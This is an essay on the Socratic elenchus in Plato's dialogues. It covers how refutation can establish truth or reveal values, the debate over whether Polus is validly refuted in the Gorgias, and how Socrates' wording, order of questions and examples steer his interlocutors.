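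In a later article, from 1991, Brickhouse and Smith look to the answerer instead. Questioning often shows a person that he holds some of his moral beliefs more deeply than others, so he can resolve his perplexity by giving up whichever conflicting belief he holds less deeply. They recognize that if his deeper beliefs are wrong, the elenchus will make him more immoral. But Socrates, they say, is confident that people's deepest moral beliefs are right, because everyone who has tried to maintain the opposite has yielded under questioning. He also takes encouragement from the oracle and from his divine sign, a voice that sometimes warned him against doing things. McPherran similarly thinks Socrates is justified in using the premises because they have survived every earlier attempt to overturn them.

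In principle, repeated testing can greatly lower an answerer's credence in a claim. If an answerer's credence in *p* has already fallen from 0.7 to 0.31, it falls again, to about 0.08, when *p* turns out to conflict with another pair of premises that are unrelated to *q* and *r* and just as credible as *q* and *r* were at the start. But if Socrates merely derives the same conflict from the same two premises again, the answerer has no new reason to doubt *p*. The value of a long record of refutations therefore depends on how varied the refutations are. In the dialogues, Socrates chooses the questions, and nearly all the people he questions are Greek men who grew up with similar ideas about virtue. They do not all yield, unless Callicles's refusal to keep answering counts as yielding. Potter notes that a premise can also survive many discussions because nobody has found a good argument against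 it yet.

The evidence inside a single argument can be stronger than this. Adams (1998) reads Socrates as proportioning his beliefs to the evidence and staying open to more. This explains why he can sound both certain and tentative, as when he tells Crito that it would be useless to object and then invites him to object. Socrates gives Charmides this sort of evidence through a long run of examples, from handwriting to boxing. McPherran treats them as an inductive argument that makes *r*, the premise that quietness is not always admirable, very probable without proving it. If McPherran is right, Socrates does argue for a premise here, contrary to Vlastos's account, and this induction is the most persuasive part of the refutation.

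Socrates offers no comparable support for the other premise, that temperance is always admirable. Someone who thought temperance was sometimes a fault could accept examples like boxing and still believe that temperance is quietness.

Santana proposes a more general source of credibility. In his dissertation, *The Problem of the Socratic Elenchus* (2003), he points out that Socrates and the answerer disagree about the thesis but agree about the premises. If both want the truth and say what they really think, each can treat the other's agreement as a check on his own judgment. In later work, Santana compares them to two people looking at a figure in the distance. If both think it is Jones, each has more reason to think so than he had alone.

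The comparison is good, but it also shows the proposal's weakness, because the two observers help each other only if each looks for himself. Socrates usually states the premise himself and asks the answerer whether it is true, which is closer to saying "That's Jones, isn't it?" to a companion who has barely looked up. A "yes" to such a question adds some support, but less than an independent opinion would. A "yes" given reluctantly, or to please a guest, adds none.

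### Benson's case for ignorance

Benson agrees that everything depends on the relative credibility of the claims. He sees nothing wrong with the form of the elenchus, since anyone who wanted to show that a thesis was false would look for premises that entail its negation. He doubts that Socrates ever treats the premises as better supported than the thesis. His "Argument Against Constructivism" has four steps:

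1. Socrates requires only one thing of a premise, that the answerer believe it.
2. He requires the same of the thesis.
3. So he recognises no difference in credibility between them.
4. So he does not take himself to have shown that the thesis is false.

The recognition condition that Benson adds to the first step doesn't affect the conclusion. He grants that people believe some things more firmly than others, but he finds no sign that Socrates counts firmness as evidence of truth. Even if Socrates did, he would need the interlocutor to believe every premise more firmly than the thesis.

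The elenchus can still show that someone is ignorant. Socrates expects anyone who knows what courage is to be consistent about it, so a conflict among Laches' beliefs shows that he does not know what courage is, whichever belief is false. This inference is much safer than Vlastos's because it does not require identifying the false claim. It also fits the mission Socrates describes in the *Apology*.

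Benson also reads Socrates as holding that nobody who lacks the definition of a quality can know anything about it, which makes the constructivist's position harder still. Neither Charmides nor Socrates can define temperance, so by this doctrine neither knows that it is always admirable. The philosopher Peter Geach complained in 1966 that the doctrine would make it impossible to search for a definition, since the searchers could not know any examples or properties to start from. Benson points out that one can still detect an inconsistency without knowing any of the claims involved. But the doctrine concerns knowledge, and Kraut's version of the argument requires only reasonable belief. Charmides can have good grounds for believing that temperance is admirable, and for giving up his definition, even if he doesn't meet this strict standard for knowledge.

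Benson's argument is weakest in the move to its third step. A court may admit all witnesses who take the oath without treating them all as equally reliable. Likewise, Socrates could admit any premise the answerer believes and still think some premises are much better than others. Socrates' requirements for a premise also do not limit what the answerer can learn from it. If Charmides is more certain that slow running is bad than he was that temperance is quietness, he has a reason to drop the definition, whatever Socrates thinks he has proved.

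Socrates also goes on after the other person's ignorance has come out. Gentzler, in *Recollection and "The Problem of the Socratic Elenchus"*, draws attention to the *Hippias Major*, in which Socrates and the sophist Hippias look for a definition of the fine, a Greek term that covers both beauty and moral worth. When Hippias runs out of answers, Socrates suggests some for them to examine together:

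- The fine is the seemly. But what is seemly always looks fine, and some fine things don't look it.
- The fine is the useful. But things can be useful for bad ends.
- The fine is whatever is useful for producing good. But then the fine produces the good as a father produces a son, and they cannot explain how the fine is itself good.
- The fine is what pleases us through sight or hearing. But they cannot say what these pleasures have in common that the pleasures of food and sex lack.

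Each proposal is an attempt to keep what was right in the previous one and fix what was wrong. If Socrates only wanted to show Hippias that he was ignorant, he would not need to test his own suggestions. Benson can answer that Socrates has methods besides the elenchus, but that only affects what we call the passage. The contradictions in it are still constructive because they give the two men reasons to discard several definitions and some idea of what a better one would have to explain, even though they don't prove any definition true.

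Gentzler also notes that Vlastos stated his problem in two ways. In 1983 he asked how a single round of questioning could prove a thesis false. In 1991 he asked how a method that can test only consistency could lead to the truth. If many rounds brought people nearer to the truth, even though no single round was a proof, that would answer the second question but not the first.

### Reaching truth by way of consistency

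Donald Davidson, an American philosopher who wrote his dissertation on Plato's *Philebus*, says in *Plato's Philosopher* (1985) that making our beliefs consistent "may as easily reduce as increase our store of knowledge," because some of them are almost certainly false and we don't know which. He nevertheless thinks that Plato, after trying more ambitious methods and finding none that satisfied him for long, returned late in life to a refined elenchus that reached truth through consistency.

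According to Davidson, Plato's return depends on the assumption that there is "enough truth in everyone" for us to hope to learn what a good life is (quoted in Gjesdal 2014, *Davidson and Gadamer on Plato's Dialectical Ethics*). This assumption is weaker than Vlastos's A, because it does not guarantee that anyone who holds a false belief also holds a true one that refutes it. It also suggests how the method could work. If most of what I believe is true, a false belief will tend to conflict with many others, and I can usually restore consistency with the fewest changes by dropping it. The method fails when false beliefs support one another, as they do in a person who has grown up with a whole system of contempt for some other group. Such a person may be able to restore consistency with fewer changes by dropping the stray true belief.

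Davidson had his own grounds for the assumption, from his work on how people understand each other. To make sense of a stranger's words, an interpreter has to suppose that most of the stranger's beliefs are true. Otherwise the interpreter can't tell what the words are about. It follows that nobody we can understand is mistaken about nearly everything. This argument is persuasive for beliefs about rain and tables. Davidson thought it also held for values, but there it is less convincing. If we agree with a cruel man about what pain is and what causes it, we can understand him when he tells us what he enjoys, even if we don't agree that he is right to enjoy it.

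Davidson also acknowledged that the early dialogues are one-sided. Gjesdal reports his observation that only the interlocutor is ever inconsistent in them, and that Plato shows no real case of Socrates learning something from the discussion. If consistency leads to truth, the questioner should sometimes be corrected too, and the *Philebus* suited Davidson better because Socrates does change his mind in it.

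The best-known modern method of this kind comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, who called it reflective equilibrium. According to the London Review of Books' *The Strangeness of Socrates*, he remarked that the ideal method of moral philosophy is Socratic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes his method as the dominant one in moral and political philosophy. A person begins with considered judgments, the moral judgments he makes when he is well informed and calm and has nothing to gain from the answer. He then looks for general principles that would explain them. When a principle and a judgment conflict, he may revise either, and he continues until they agree.

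Suppose someone believes that lying is always wrong, but also that she did nothing wrong when she falsely told her host that the dinner was delicious. She could decide that the compliment was wrong after all. Or she could narrow the principle to lies that harm or exploit the person who hears them, and test it on other cases, such as a doctor's lie to a frightened patient. Socrates treats one claim as the target of a refutation, whereas in reflective equilibrium any claim can be revised, and which one she gives up depends on what fits best with the rest of what she thinks. In the *narrow* version of the method, she only removes inconsistencies from the judgments she started with. In the *wide* version, which Rawls preferred, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from outside ethics, and she may end up with a very different outlook. Rawls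 doubted that anyone could ever consider all the possible principles and arguments, so wide equilibrium is an ideal to approach.

The method requires much more than consistency, which a person can easily achieve by having few opinions. Gentzler thinks that Socrates also wants beliefs that cover a wide range of cases and explain one another, and compares this goal to a reflective equilibrium that no further thought or experience could upset. But Rawls himself accepted, in a 1975 paper that Gentzler quotes, that many contrary moral conceptions might survive even if everyone reached wide equilibrium. The process starts from a person's actual judgments and changes them only as far as he comes to agree, and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone can be well informed, sincere and confident, and still be grossly wrong.

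### The consistent villain

The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined a man, named Caligula after the Roman emperor, who wants above all to make other people suffer and whose beliefs and aims are perfectly coherent. Socrates could not refute him by questioning, because nothing he believes implies that he should stop. Caligula would agree that his victims suffer and hate it, and would say that this is why he hurts them. Most of us are as sure that he is wrong as we are of anything in ethics. If he is, a person can have consistent values and still be wrong about how to live.

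Sharon Street calls such characters ideally coherent eccentrics. She holds that what someone has reason to do depends on that person's own values, so she accepts that a truly coherent Caligula would have reason to torture people. Her best-known eccentric comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. *Examples of Irrational Desires* (2007) quotes Parfit's description of a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he never cares about those on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. When Tuesday comes, he minds the agony as much as anyone would.

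A man who doesn't care about his pain on future Tuesdays may be less coherent than he looks. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) takes up Street's point that if his preferences change at midnight, his earlier and later selves are in conflict, because the earlier one arranges agony that the later one will have to endure. *Examples of Irrational Desires* adds that his preference is arbitrary, because it treats like cases differently, and that a more coherent set of desires would count Tuesday's pleasures like any other day's. A good questioner could use this against him, but not against Caligula, who makes no exceptions and wants everyone to suffer alike. We could ask Caligula why his own pain should matter more than other people's, but that works only if he accepts that a difference between persons is as arbitrary as a difference between days, and he has no reason to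 accept it.

A fair reply is that we know of no real person like this Caligula. Actual bullies tend to complain when someone treats them unfairly, which gives a questioner something to work with. Even Thrasymachus, who called injustice a virtue, conceded enough for Socrates to refute him. This is the sensible part of Kraut's point that people's moral beliefs are somewhat fixed, and it may be all Socrates needs in practice. But then the method works because people grow up with similar attachments. Among people who had grown up with bad ones, the same questioning would expose and remove the decent belief that didn't fit.

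Brickhouse and Smith were therefore right to worry about deeply held beliefs that are wrong. Their worry shows that the elenchus could be a good guide to what someone values but a bad guide to what is right. Gentzler suggests that Rawls may have made a similar distinction, since he took reflective equilibrium to reveal the moral conceptions that people hold, or would hold under suitable conditions, rather than an objective moral truth. A Caligula whose values were not perfectly coherent could learn a good deal about himself from Socrates without becoming a better man. He might find, for instance, that he would give up his rank sooner than his cruelty.

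A contradiction doesn't show which claim is false, but this is much less of an obstacle for someone who wants to know what he values. He can see which claim he is prepared to give up, and this is evidence of what he cares about. Charmides gave up his definition of temperance as quietness and kept the belief that temperance is always admirable. If the choice was his own, we learn something about him from it, even if he was mistaken about temperance. But he chose only among the claims that Socrates had put in front of him.

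## How the questioner steers the answers

Socrates picked the claims that Charmides had to choose among, and he also decided how to word them, what order to raise them in, which examples to use and when to move on. A questioner is steering when choices like these change the answerer's conclusion in ways that the merits of the claims don't explain. Every conversation involves some steering, so what matters is how much of the result depends on it. The refutation of Polus in the *Gorgias* is a good test case because scholars have gone through it line by line and still disagree about whether it works.

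### The argument against Polus

Polus thinks that Archelaus, the ruler of Macedon, is happy because he committed terrible crimes and went unpunished. Socrates sets Polus' thesis, that suffering injustice is worse than doing it, against his admission that doing it is more shameful. The Greek for "shameful", *aischron*, also means "ugly", and its opposite is *kalon*, the "fine" that Socrates and Hippias tried to define. Renaud (2003), in *Commettre l'injustice est pire que la subir*, places Polus between Gorgias, who assumes that what is just is fine and what is fine is good, and Callicles, who denies that justice is either. Polus grants that justice is fine but denies that it is good, and Socrates tries to show that he can't consistently hold both views.

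The argument has four steps:

1. Whatever is more shameful than something else is either more painful or worse, or both.
2. Doing injustice is more shameful than suffering it.
3. Doing injustice is not more painful than suffering it.
4. Therefore, doing injustice is worse than suffering it.

This is an argument by elimination. Doing injustice must exceed suffering it in pain or in badness, and it doesn't exceed it in pain, so it must exceed it in badness. Polus himself says that doing injustice is more shameful, and it looks obvious that it isn't more painful, since a torturer is in less pain than his victim. The argument therefore depends mostly on the premise that whatever is more shameful must be more painful or worse.

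Plato has Socrates build that first step from examples. Socrates suggests that we call a body beautiful either because it is useful or because it delights the people who look at it. He asks whether Polus can add anything to that, and Polus can't. Socrates then says the same of shapes, colours, sounds and music, and of laws and studies. Polus congratulates him on defining the fine by pleasure and good. Socrates had said "benefit", and Polus's own change to "good" helps Socrates. Polus then agrees that the shameful must involve the opposites, pain and evil, and he loses the argument a few questions later.

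### Painful to whom?

In "Was Polus Refuted?" (1967), Vlastos argued that Socrates had not refuted Polus. Pakaluk (2005), in *Did Vlastos Refute the Refutation of Polus?*, explains the objection. The word "painful" is incomplete until we know who feels the pain. Socrates' definition of the beautiful referred to the pleasure of people who look at beautiful things. Shameful things, in the matching definition, are painful to those who see, hear or think about them, or else bad. But when Socrates compares doing injustice with suffering it, he asks whether wrongdoers are in more pain than their victims, although Polus had not agreed to anything about either group's pain.

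Socrates should have asked whether doing injustice or suffering it is more painful to contemplate, given the definition Polus accepted. Vlastos thought this question had no clear answer. Polus could have said that most people feel resentment more easily and more strongly than pity, so the sight of a prosperous villain pains them more than the sight of an innocent victim. Doing injustice would then be more shameful because it is more painful to contemplate, and it wouldn't follow that it is worse.

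| Whose pain? | "The more shameful is more painful or worse" | "Doing injustice is not more painful" | Do they support the conclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The onlookers' throughout | What Polus agreed to | Doubtful | Only if the doubtful premise is true |
| The doer's and the sufferer's throughout | Not what the examples showed | True | Only if Socrates can defend the definition |
| The onlookers' first, then the doer's and the sufferer's | What Polus agreed to | True | No, because "painful" has changed its meaning |

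The word "worse" raises the same difficulty. Good laws presumably benefit the citizens, so by that standard injustice might be shameful because it is worse for the victim or the city. But Polus' thesis was about what a man would choose for himself, and Socrates ends by asking him whether he would choose the greater evil. To reach that question, Socrates needs to show that doing injustice is worse for the person who does it, and the argument from beautiful bodies and good laws doesn't show this.

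In *But the Refutation Wasn't Refuted* (2005), Pakaluk defends the argument against Vlastos's objection by drawing on the *Euthyphro*, where Socrates argues that the gods love pious acts because the acts are pious, not the other way round. Similarly, the distress we feel when we judge an act shameful can't be what makes it shameful, because the distress results from the judgment. The pain in the definition must therefore lie in doing or suffering the act. On this reading, Socrates names two general grounds for recoiling from something, that it hurts and that it is bad. The argument is then valid whatever Polus's reasons for accepting the definition.

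This is a good defence of an argument Socrates could have given, but it fits the actual conversation less well. People may well call a body beautiful because it delights them, which was Socrates' own example. Polus' reasons also matter if we want to know what he values. He agreed to a claim he had tested on sights and sounds, and Socrates then used it to settle how a man should live.

A reader of Pakaluk's post raised a separate problem, which is that the argument only compares two sides of one wrong, such as cheating someone and being cheated. It doesn't show that lying to someone is worse than suffering some terrible injustice at his hands. But Socrates later says he has proved that the wrongdoer is *always* more wretched than the person he wrongs, which sounds much more general.

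James Doyle thought that the refutation exposes something true about Polus even if Vlastos is right about the logic. Polus wants to say that everyone would really like to be a tyrant and also to keep the respectable opinion that injustice is shameful. Doyle calls this "soft" immoralism and thinks it is unstable, because if Polus means what he says about shame, he can't also think that the tyrant has the best life. Doyle has a point, but people often think that something is both shameful and good for them. A soldier who thinks that running from a battle is shameful but better for him than dying is torn, but he hasn't contradicted himself.

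*The Refutation of Polus in Plato's Gorgias Revisited* (2016) takes the middle position that Socrates' argument is incomplete rather than fallacious. One of its main premises needs support, which Socrates provides later, in his conversation with Callicles and in the story of the afterlife that ends the dialogue. Polus therefore had to answer without hearing the support that a reader of the whole *Gorgias* can weigh.

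### Shameful by nature or by convention

Callicles blames shame for Polus' concession, but he also accuses Socrates of a trick with the word "shameful". He says that nature and convention are mostly opposed. When someone speaks of what is shameful by convention, he claims, Socrates questions him as if he meant shameful by nature, and vice versa.

Roberts, in *Callicles' Critique & the Argumentative Structure of Plato's Gorgias*, rewrites the argument as Callicles hears it:

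1. Whatever is more shameful *by nature* is more painful or worse.
2. Doing injustice is more shameful *by convention*, but not by nature.
3. Doing injustice is not more painful than suffering it.

Nothing follows from these three premises about whether doing injustice is worse than suffering it, so Polus can accept them all and keep his thesis. Vlastos and Callicles locate the fault in different words, but both say that Polus agrees to a word in one sense and Socrates uses it in another.

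Roberts, like Doyle, thinks Callicles reads too much into Polus' answer, because nobody has mentioned nature and convention before this point and nothing suggests that Polus had the contrast in mind. On this reading, Socrates didn't deliberately twist Polus' meaning, but he still steered the argument. If Polus had no settled meaning, the outcome depended on Socrates not asking whether by "shameful" he meant what people call shameful or what really is, since Polus might have given either answer.

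Socrates replies to the charge by getting Callicles to say that "better", "superior" and "stronger" mean the same. He then argues that the many are stronger than any one man, so their rules are the rules of the better people and are fine by nature. Since the many also hold that doing injustice is more shameful than suffering it, Socrates concludes that it is more shameful by nature as well as by convention. Callicles calls this word-catching and says he never meant that a rabble of slaves with strong bodies could make the law. Roberts judges that Socrates' reply fails.

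On Roberts's reading, Socrates then answers indirectly. Callicles believes that suffering injustice is worse than doing it because he thinks the best life is one of huge appetites, all of them satisfied. Socrates spends the next long stretch of the dialogue attacking that view of the good life, and Roberts thinks the original argument stands once that view is refuted. This explains why Socrates later says that what Polus conceded was true after all. The answer is less satisfactory as logic, because refuting someone's reason for a belief doesn't show that the belief is false. Socrates would still need to show that whatever people call shameful is bad for the person who does it.

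### Order, wording and length

Early in the exchange, Socrates asks Polus whether doing injustice must also be worse if it is more shameful. Polus says, "Not at all." Socrates drops the question, turns to beautiful bodies, and returns to it after more than a dozen small agreements, and this time Polus says yes. Polus may have learned something on the way, but he might have resisted if Socrates had told him what the definition of "fine" was for.

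The order of the questions also determines which claim seems to be at fault when the contradiction appears. Socrates could have used the same claims but finished his examples first, then asked whether the definition was wrong, since Polus held that doing injustice is more shameful but neither more painful nor worse. Polus would probably have given up the definition, which he had only just accepted. Instead, Socrates settled the definition early, so the contradiction seemed to refute Polus's thesis.

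Polus says very little while this happens. His longest contribution praises the definition that Socrates then uses to refute him. Near the end, Socrates asks whether he would prefer the greater evil and the greater shame to the lesser, and tells him to submit to the argument as if to a doctor and answer "yes or no". A patient is a poor model for someone who is supposed to be examining a claim. Answering only yes or no also leaves Polus no room to say that something went wrong earlier in the argument, which is probably what he felt.

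Socrates also insists on short answers, as he does in the *Protagoras*. Protagoras says that some things are good even though they don't profit human beings. Some are good only for horses, cattle or dogs, and others for trees. He adds that dung is good for a plant's roots but ruins its young shoots, and that oil is bad for plants and for the hair of every animal except man. The listeners applaud. Socrates says that he is forgetful and can't follow long speeches, and asks for shorter answers. Protagoras asks who is to decide how long an answer should be, but Socrates doesn't say. Protagoras then points out that he would never have made his name if he had always argued the way his opponents demanded.

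Socrates gets up to go, and their host Callias grabs his cloak. Hippias proposes an umpire to keep Socrates's and Protagoras's speeches to a reasonable length. Socrates objects that an inferior umpire shouldn't supervise his betters, an equal would be superfluous, and nobody is wiser than Protagoras. He suggests that Protagoras ask the questions for a while, with everyone present supervising, and then go back to giving short answers. Protagoras agrees, very unwillingly.

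Alcibiades makes the best case for Socrates' rule that answers be short when he says that a long speaker can fend off an argument until most of the audience has forgotten the question. He adds that Socrates himself won't forget, despite claiming a poor memory. But the speech that prompted the quarrel was relevant. Protagoras was saying that "good" is incomplete until we know for whom or for what. Polus needed that sort of distinction, and it can't be expressed in a yes or no. The rule also restricts Protagoras more than Socrates. When Protagoras takes his turn as questioner, he asks about a poem, and Socrates replies with a speech far longer than the one that prompted the quarrel.

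### Examples and praise

Examples can steer an answerer as much as wording does. Socrates began with Polus on things we look at and listen to, where *aischron* naturally means "ugly" and the onlooker's reaction is what counts. If he had begun with a man who runs from battle or breaks a promise for money, Polus might have noticed at once that a shameful act can profit the person who does it, and refused the definition.

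Callicles openly objects to Socrates' examples. When he says that the wiser man should have more than other people, Socrates asks whether a doctor should then get the most food, the best weaver the largest coat and the shoemaker the biggest shoes. Callicles replies that Socrates never stops talking of "cobblers and fullers, cooks and doctors". The examples are unfair, since Callicles was thinking of political power, but to answer them he has to explain that he means people who are wise about public affairs and brave enough to carry out their plans. Absurd examples help an answerer clarify his position if he objects to them. Polus, who accepted the examples Socrates gave him, learned less from them.

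Before questioning Callicles, Socrates tells him that he has the knowledge, goodwill and frankness needed to test another man's soul. He says Gorgias and Polus were too bashful. If Callicles agrees with him, they can take the point as settled, because Callicles would never concede anything out of modesty or a lack of wisdom. Roberts calls this praise "overcooked", but it also helps Socrates. Callicles will now look timid if he starts to hedge, and Socrates has said in advance that his agreement will count as proof. A little later, Socrates begs Callicles to teach more gently, saying that he will otherwise leave the school. Callicles tells him he is being sarcastic, so he can see some of what Socrates is doing, but he goes on answering.

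### The geometry lesson

In the *Meno*, Socrates says that he can question someone without putting anything into their head. He calls over one of Meno's slaves, a boy who has never studied geometry, and draws a square with sides two feet long and an area of four square feet. He then asks the boy how long the sides of a square with twice that area would be.

Plato has the boy answer wrongly twice. The boy first says that the side must be doubled to four feet, and Socrates shows him that this gives sixteen square feet, not eight. The boy sees that the side must be longer than two feet and shorter than four, and tries three, which gives nine square feet. He then says that he doesn't know, and Socrates tells Meno that the boy is better off now that he no longer thinks he knows.

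Socrates next invites Meno to watch for any sign of teaching. He draws four of the original squares together, making one large square of sixteen square feet. Then he asks whether a line from corner to corner cuts each small square in half. The four diagonals enclose a tilted square made of four halves. Each half is two square feet, so the tilted square has an area of eight, and its side is the diagonal of the original. (By Pythagoras' theorem the diagonal is √8 feet, about 2.83. The boy could not have found this by trying whole numbers, which may be why Socrates told him to point to the line if he didn't want to calculate.)

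Socrates seems to do more than ask questions in the geometry lesson in the *Meno*. He draws the diagonal that solves the problem, and he states the final theorem for the boy to agree to. A reader who suspects that Socrates steers Polus's answers will find him doing the same with the boy.

The boy's wrong answers in Plato's *Meno* show that he is thinking, so the usual reply that he isn't just saying what Socrates wants is partly right. At one point in the second half, he also says that he doesn't understand, and Socrates asks again in another way. But even his mistakes follow the questions. Socrates talks about a square twice as large, and the boy says its side is twice as long. Socrates gets him to say that the side is between two and four feet, and the boy says three. He makes no mistakes after the diagonal appears, when the questions have become much more leading.

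The leading questions do less harm here than in the *Gorgias* because the boy can check the result. He can count the halves in the drawing and see that they come to eight square feet. If Socrates had drawn the wrong line, the total would not have been eight. Polus can only ask himself whether each claim seems true, and Socrates' wording and examples affect how it seems. So the lesson supports only the claim that heavy prompting can produce real understanding when the answerer can check each step for himself, and Socrates needs a broader claim for ethics.

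### A little at each step

Plato knew that listeners might feel cheated by Socrates' questioning. In the *Republic*, Adeimantus tells Socrates that nobody can answer him, but that his hearers think the argument leads them astray a little at each step because they are unskilled at asking and answering questions. These small errors add up until all their earlier opinions seem to have been reversed. Adeimantus compares them to weak draughts players whom an expert traps until they have no move left.

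The complaint makes sense even if every answer was reasonable. Suppose someone makes fourteen independent concessions and is 95 per cent sure of each. He is right to grant each one, but the probability that all fourteen are true is 0.95 to the fourteenth power, or about 0.49. A conclusion that needs all of them is therefore slightly more likely than not to rest on at least one false concession. Someone who feels sure that he went wrong somewhere, but can't say where, may be right.

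The draughts comparison accounts for the direction of the errors, which the arithmetic leaves out. Small random errors would sometimes favour one side and sometimes the other, but errors made against an expert tend to favour the expert, who knows where the game is heading and chooses the moves that lead there. A beaten player learns that he is the weaker player, but not which colour deserved to win. Adeimantus likewise says that Socrates' hearers still think they are right. He adds that people who stay with philosophy too long turn out strange or useless. Socrates answers that part of the complaint at length, agreeing that the best of them are useless to their cities, but he doesn't answer the part about his questions.

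### Sophists who refute either answer

Plato also portrays questioners who do nothing but steer. In the *Euthydemus*, two brothers, Euthydemus and Dionysodorus, show off their skill on a boy named Cleinias. Euthydemus asks him whether the people who learn are the wise or the ignorant. Before Cleinias can answer, Dionysodorus whispers to Socrates that they will refute the boy whichever answer he gives. Cleinias says the wise. Euthydemus then gets him to agree that learners don't yet know what they are learning, so they must be ignorant. Dionysodorus at once asks which boys learn what the schoolmaster dictates. Cleinias says the wise ones, which contradicts what he has just accepted. Socrates explains to him that the Greek verb for "learn" can mean either acquiring knowledge or using the knowledge one has to understand something.

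The Greek name for this sort of arguing is eristic, from the word for strife. Chance (1992), in *Plato's Euthydemus*, treats the brothers as the opposite of the true philosopher and quotes the classicist Lewis Campbell's name for eristic, the "ape of the elenchus". Eristic does closely resemble the elenchus. The brothers ask short questions, demand quick answers, and win by shifting between two senses of a word. Vlastos and Callicles each say that Socrates' argument against Polus depends on a shift of that kind, although Vlastos attributes it to Plato's misjudgment and Callicles to Socrates' cunning.

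The brothers could refute Cleinias whatever he said, but Socrates' argument against Polus depended on Polus' answer. If Polus had denied that doing injustice is more shameful than suffering it, the argument would have lacked a premise it needed. Callicles does deny this, at least as a matter of nature, and Socrates has to start again, and his first attempt fails. This is good evidence that Polus' refutation depended partly on something he brought to the conversation and not only on Socrates' skill.

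The end of the *Protagoras* looks at first like another case in which Socrates refutes both answers. He began by doubting that virtue can be taught, and Protagoras, who taught it for a living, said it could. By the end, as Plato tells it, Socrates argues that justice, temperance and courage are all knowledge, which would make virtue teachable if anything is. Protagoras now insists that virtue is almost anything but knowledge. Socrates imagines the discussion as a person laughing at them both for changing places.

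This reversal counts somewhat against the idea that Socrates only leads people to where he already stands. Socrates has argued himself into trouble too, which is an exception to Davidson's remark that the other speaker is always the inconsistent one in the early dialogues. He also wants to go back and work out what virtue is, whereas the brothers move on to another trick. But Socrates asked nearly all the questions that produced the reversal, and only he changed his position willingly. Protagoras first nods, then nods reluctantly, then falls silent and tells Socrates to finish by himself. He gives the last answer "to oblige" Socrates, who, he says, has set his heart on making him answer.

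### What separates Socrates from the sophists

A sceptic could say that only Plato's sympathy separates Socrates from the brothers, since Plato wrote both parts and gave the brothers the sillier arguments. Some ancient evidence supports the sceptic. Chance notes that Isocrates, who ran a rival school, applied the word "eristic" to Socrates' followers and even to Plato, and that the word was a convenient insult for anyone to use. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick went further and argued that eristic began among Socrates' own pupils. Outside observers evidently could not always tell Socratic questioning from eristic.

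Many of Socrates' defenders appeal to his aim. Renaud, in *Dialectic as True Rhetoric in Plato's Gorgias*, argues that Socratic refutation is itself a kind of rhetoric, but unlike ordinary rhetoric it aims at what is best for the listener rather than at his pleasure. Refutation frees people from ignorance as bitter medicine frees them from disease. Renaud also quotes Cicero, the Roman orator, who said that Plato seemed to him the consummate orator precisely when making fun of orators.

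Wallace, in *Seeking Justice in Plato's Gorgias*, accepts that Socrates serves justice, but thinks he does it with tactics he condemns in others. Socrates tells Polus that the way to harm an enemy who has wronged somebody else is to help him escape punishment. He adds that one must take care not to be wronged by the enemy oneself, but never says what to do if that happens. Wallace thinks Socrates leaves this vague on purpose, so that his listeners can assume they may still go to court and won't resist the argument. The evidence is thin, since W. R. M. Lamb, who translated the dialogue, took the advice about enemies as humour. But Wallace is right that Socrates scolds Polus for evasive answers and for trying to frighten him with a description of torture, yet is not always plain or unemotional himself.

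Readers also disagree about whether his aim was good. Socrates tells Gorgias that he asks his questions for the sake of the argument. Güremen, in *The Refutation of Gorgias*, doesn't believe him and thinks he wanted to defeat Gorgias. Polus suspected something similar, complaining that Socrates had led Gorgias into contradicting himself with questions that nobody could decently answer the other way. But at one point Socrates suspects he knows what Gorgias means by persuasion and asks anyway, so that Gorgias can finish his statement in his own way and neither of them jumps to conclusions about what the other means. This is a real precaution against steering, and an answerer can observe it more easily than he can judge the questioner's aim. Even a questioner with the best intentions can lead people into his own mistake.

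Socrates says that he would be glad to be refuted if he says anything false, and would count it a greater benefit than refuting someone else, since it is better to escape a great evil oneself than to free another person from it. He offers to stop if Gorgias doesn't feel the same. The brothers in the *Euthydemus* make no such offer. But his willingness to be refuted matters little if nobody present can refute him. Socrates lets Polus take over the questioning, and Polus is soon asking whatever Socrates tells him to. "Ask me now what art I take cookery to be," says Socrates, and Polus asks. Socrates is now nominally the answerer, but he still controls the conversation.

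The answerer's most useful protection is being allowed to retract an admission. When Polus complains about how Socrates treated Gorgias, Socrates offers to take back anything Polus thinks they wrongly admitted, provided that Polus keeps his speeches short. The brothers Euthydemus and Dionysodorus do the opposite. Euthydemus objects when Socrates qualifies an answer, and Dionysodorus mocks him for bringing up what they said earlier. An answerer who can change an earlier premise has some defence against the order of the questions, because he can reconsider his claims once he sees where they lead. He could decide, for example, that he cares more about his thesis than about a definition of beauty.

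Polus gets a second chance to retract. When he calls the consequences of the argument extraordinary, Socrates tells him that he must either overturn what they said before or accept what follows. Polus accepts what follows. To retract, he would have had to find the faulty step on the spot, in front of an audience. Vlastos, who had the text to study, found a candidate more than two thousand years later, and other scholars still dispute whether it was the right one.

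## What shame does in a refutation

In the *Gorgias*, Polus has to look for the faulty step in front of an audience that has just heard Gorgias give a display speech. Callicles, who is in that audience, thinks its presence is why Polus lost. In his view, Polus knew he should reject the premise that doing injustice is more shameful than suffering it, but was too ashamed to do so in public. If Callicles is right, Socrates refuted Polus with a premise Polus didn't believe, and the refutation mainly shows what a man could decently say in front of others.

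### How Gorgias contradicts himself

Polus had already made the same complaint on Gorgias' behalf. Gorgias had invited anyone present to ask him anything and said that nobody had asked him a new question for years. Socrates told him that some listeners probably wanted to become Gorgias' pupils but would be ashamed to press him, so he should treat Socrates' questions as theirs too. Before Gorgias had conceded anything, Socrates offered to stop. The listeners applauded for more, and shame kept Gorgias in the conversation. He said it would be shameful to refuse after inviting any question.

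As Plato writes the exchange, Gorgias gets into trouble in five steps:

1. A pupil may misuse rhetoric, just as a trained boxer may hit his own father. We should blame the pupil and not the teacher.
2. If a pupil doesn't know what is just, Gorgias will teach him that too.
3. Someone who has learned building is a builder, and someone who has learned music is a musician. So someone who has learned what is just is a just man.
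4. A just man never wishes to act unjustly.
5. So a man trained by Gorgias will never wish to misuse rhetoric, which contradicts step 1.

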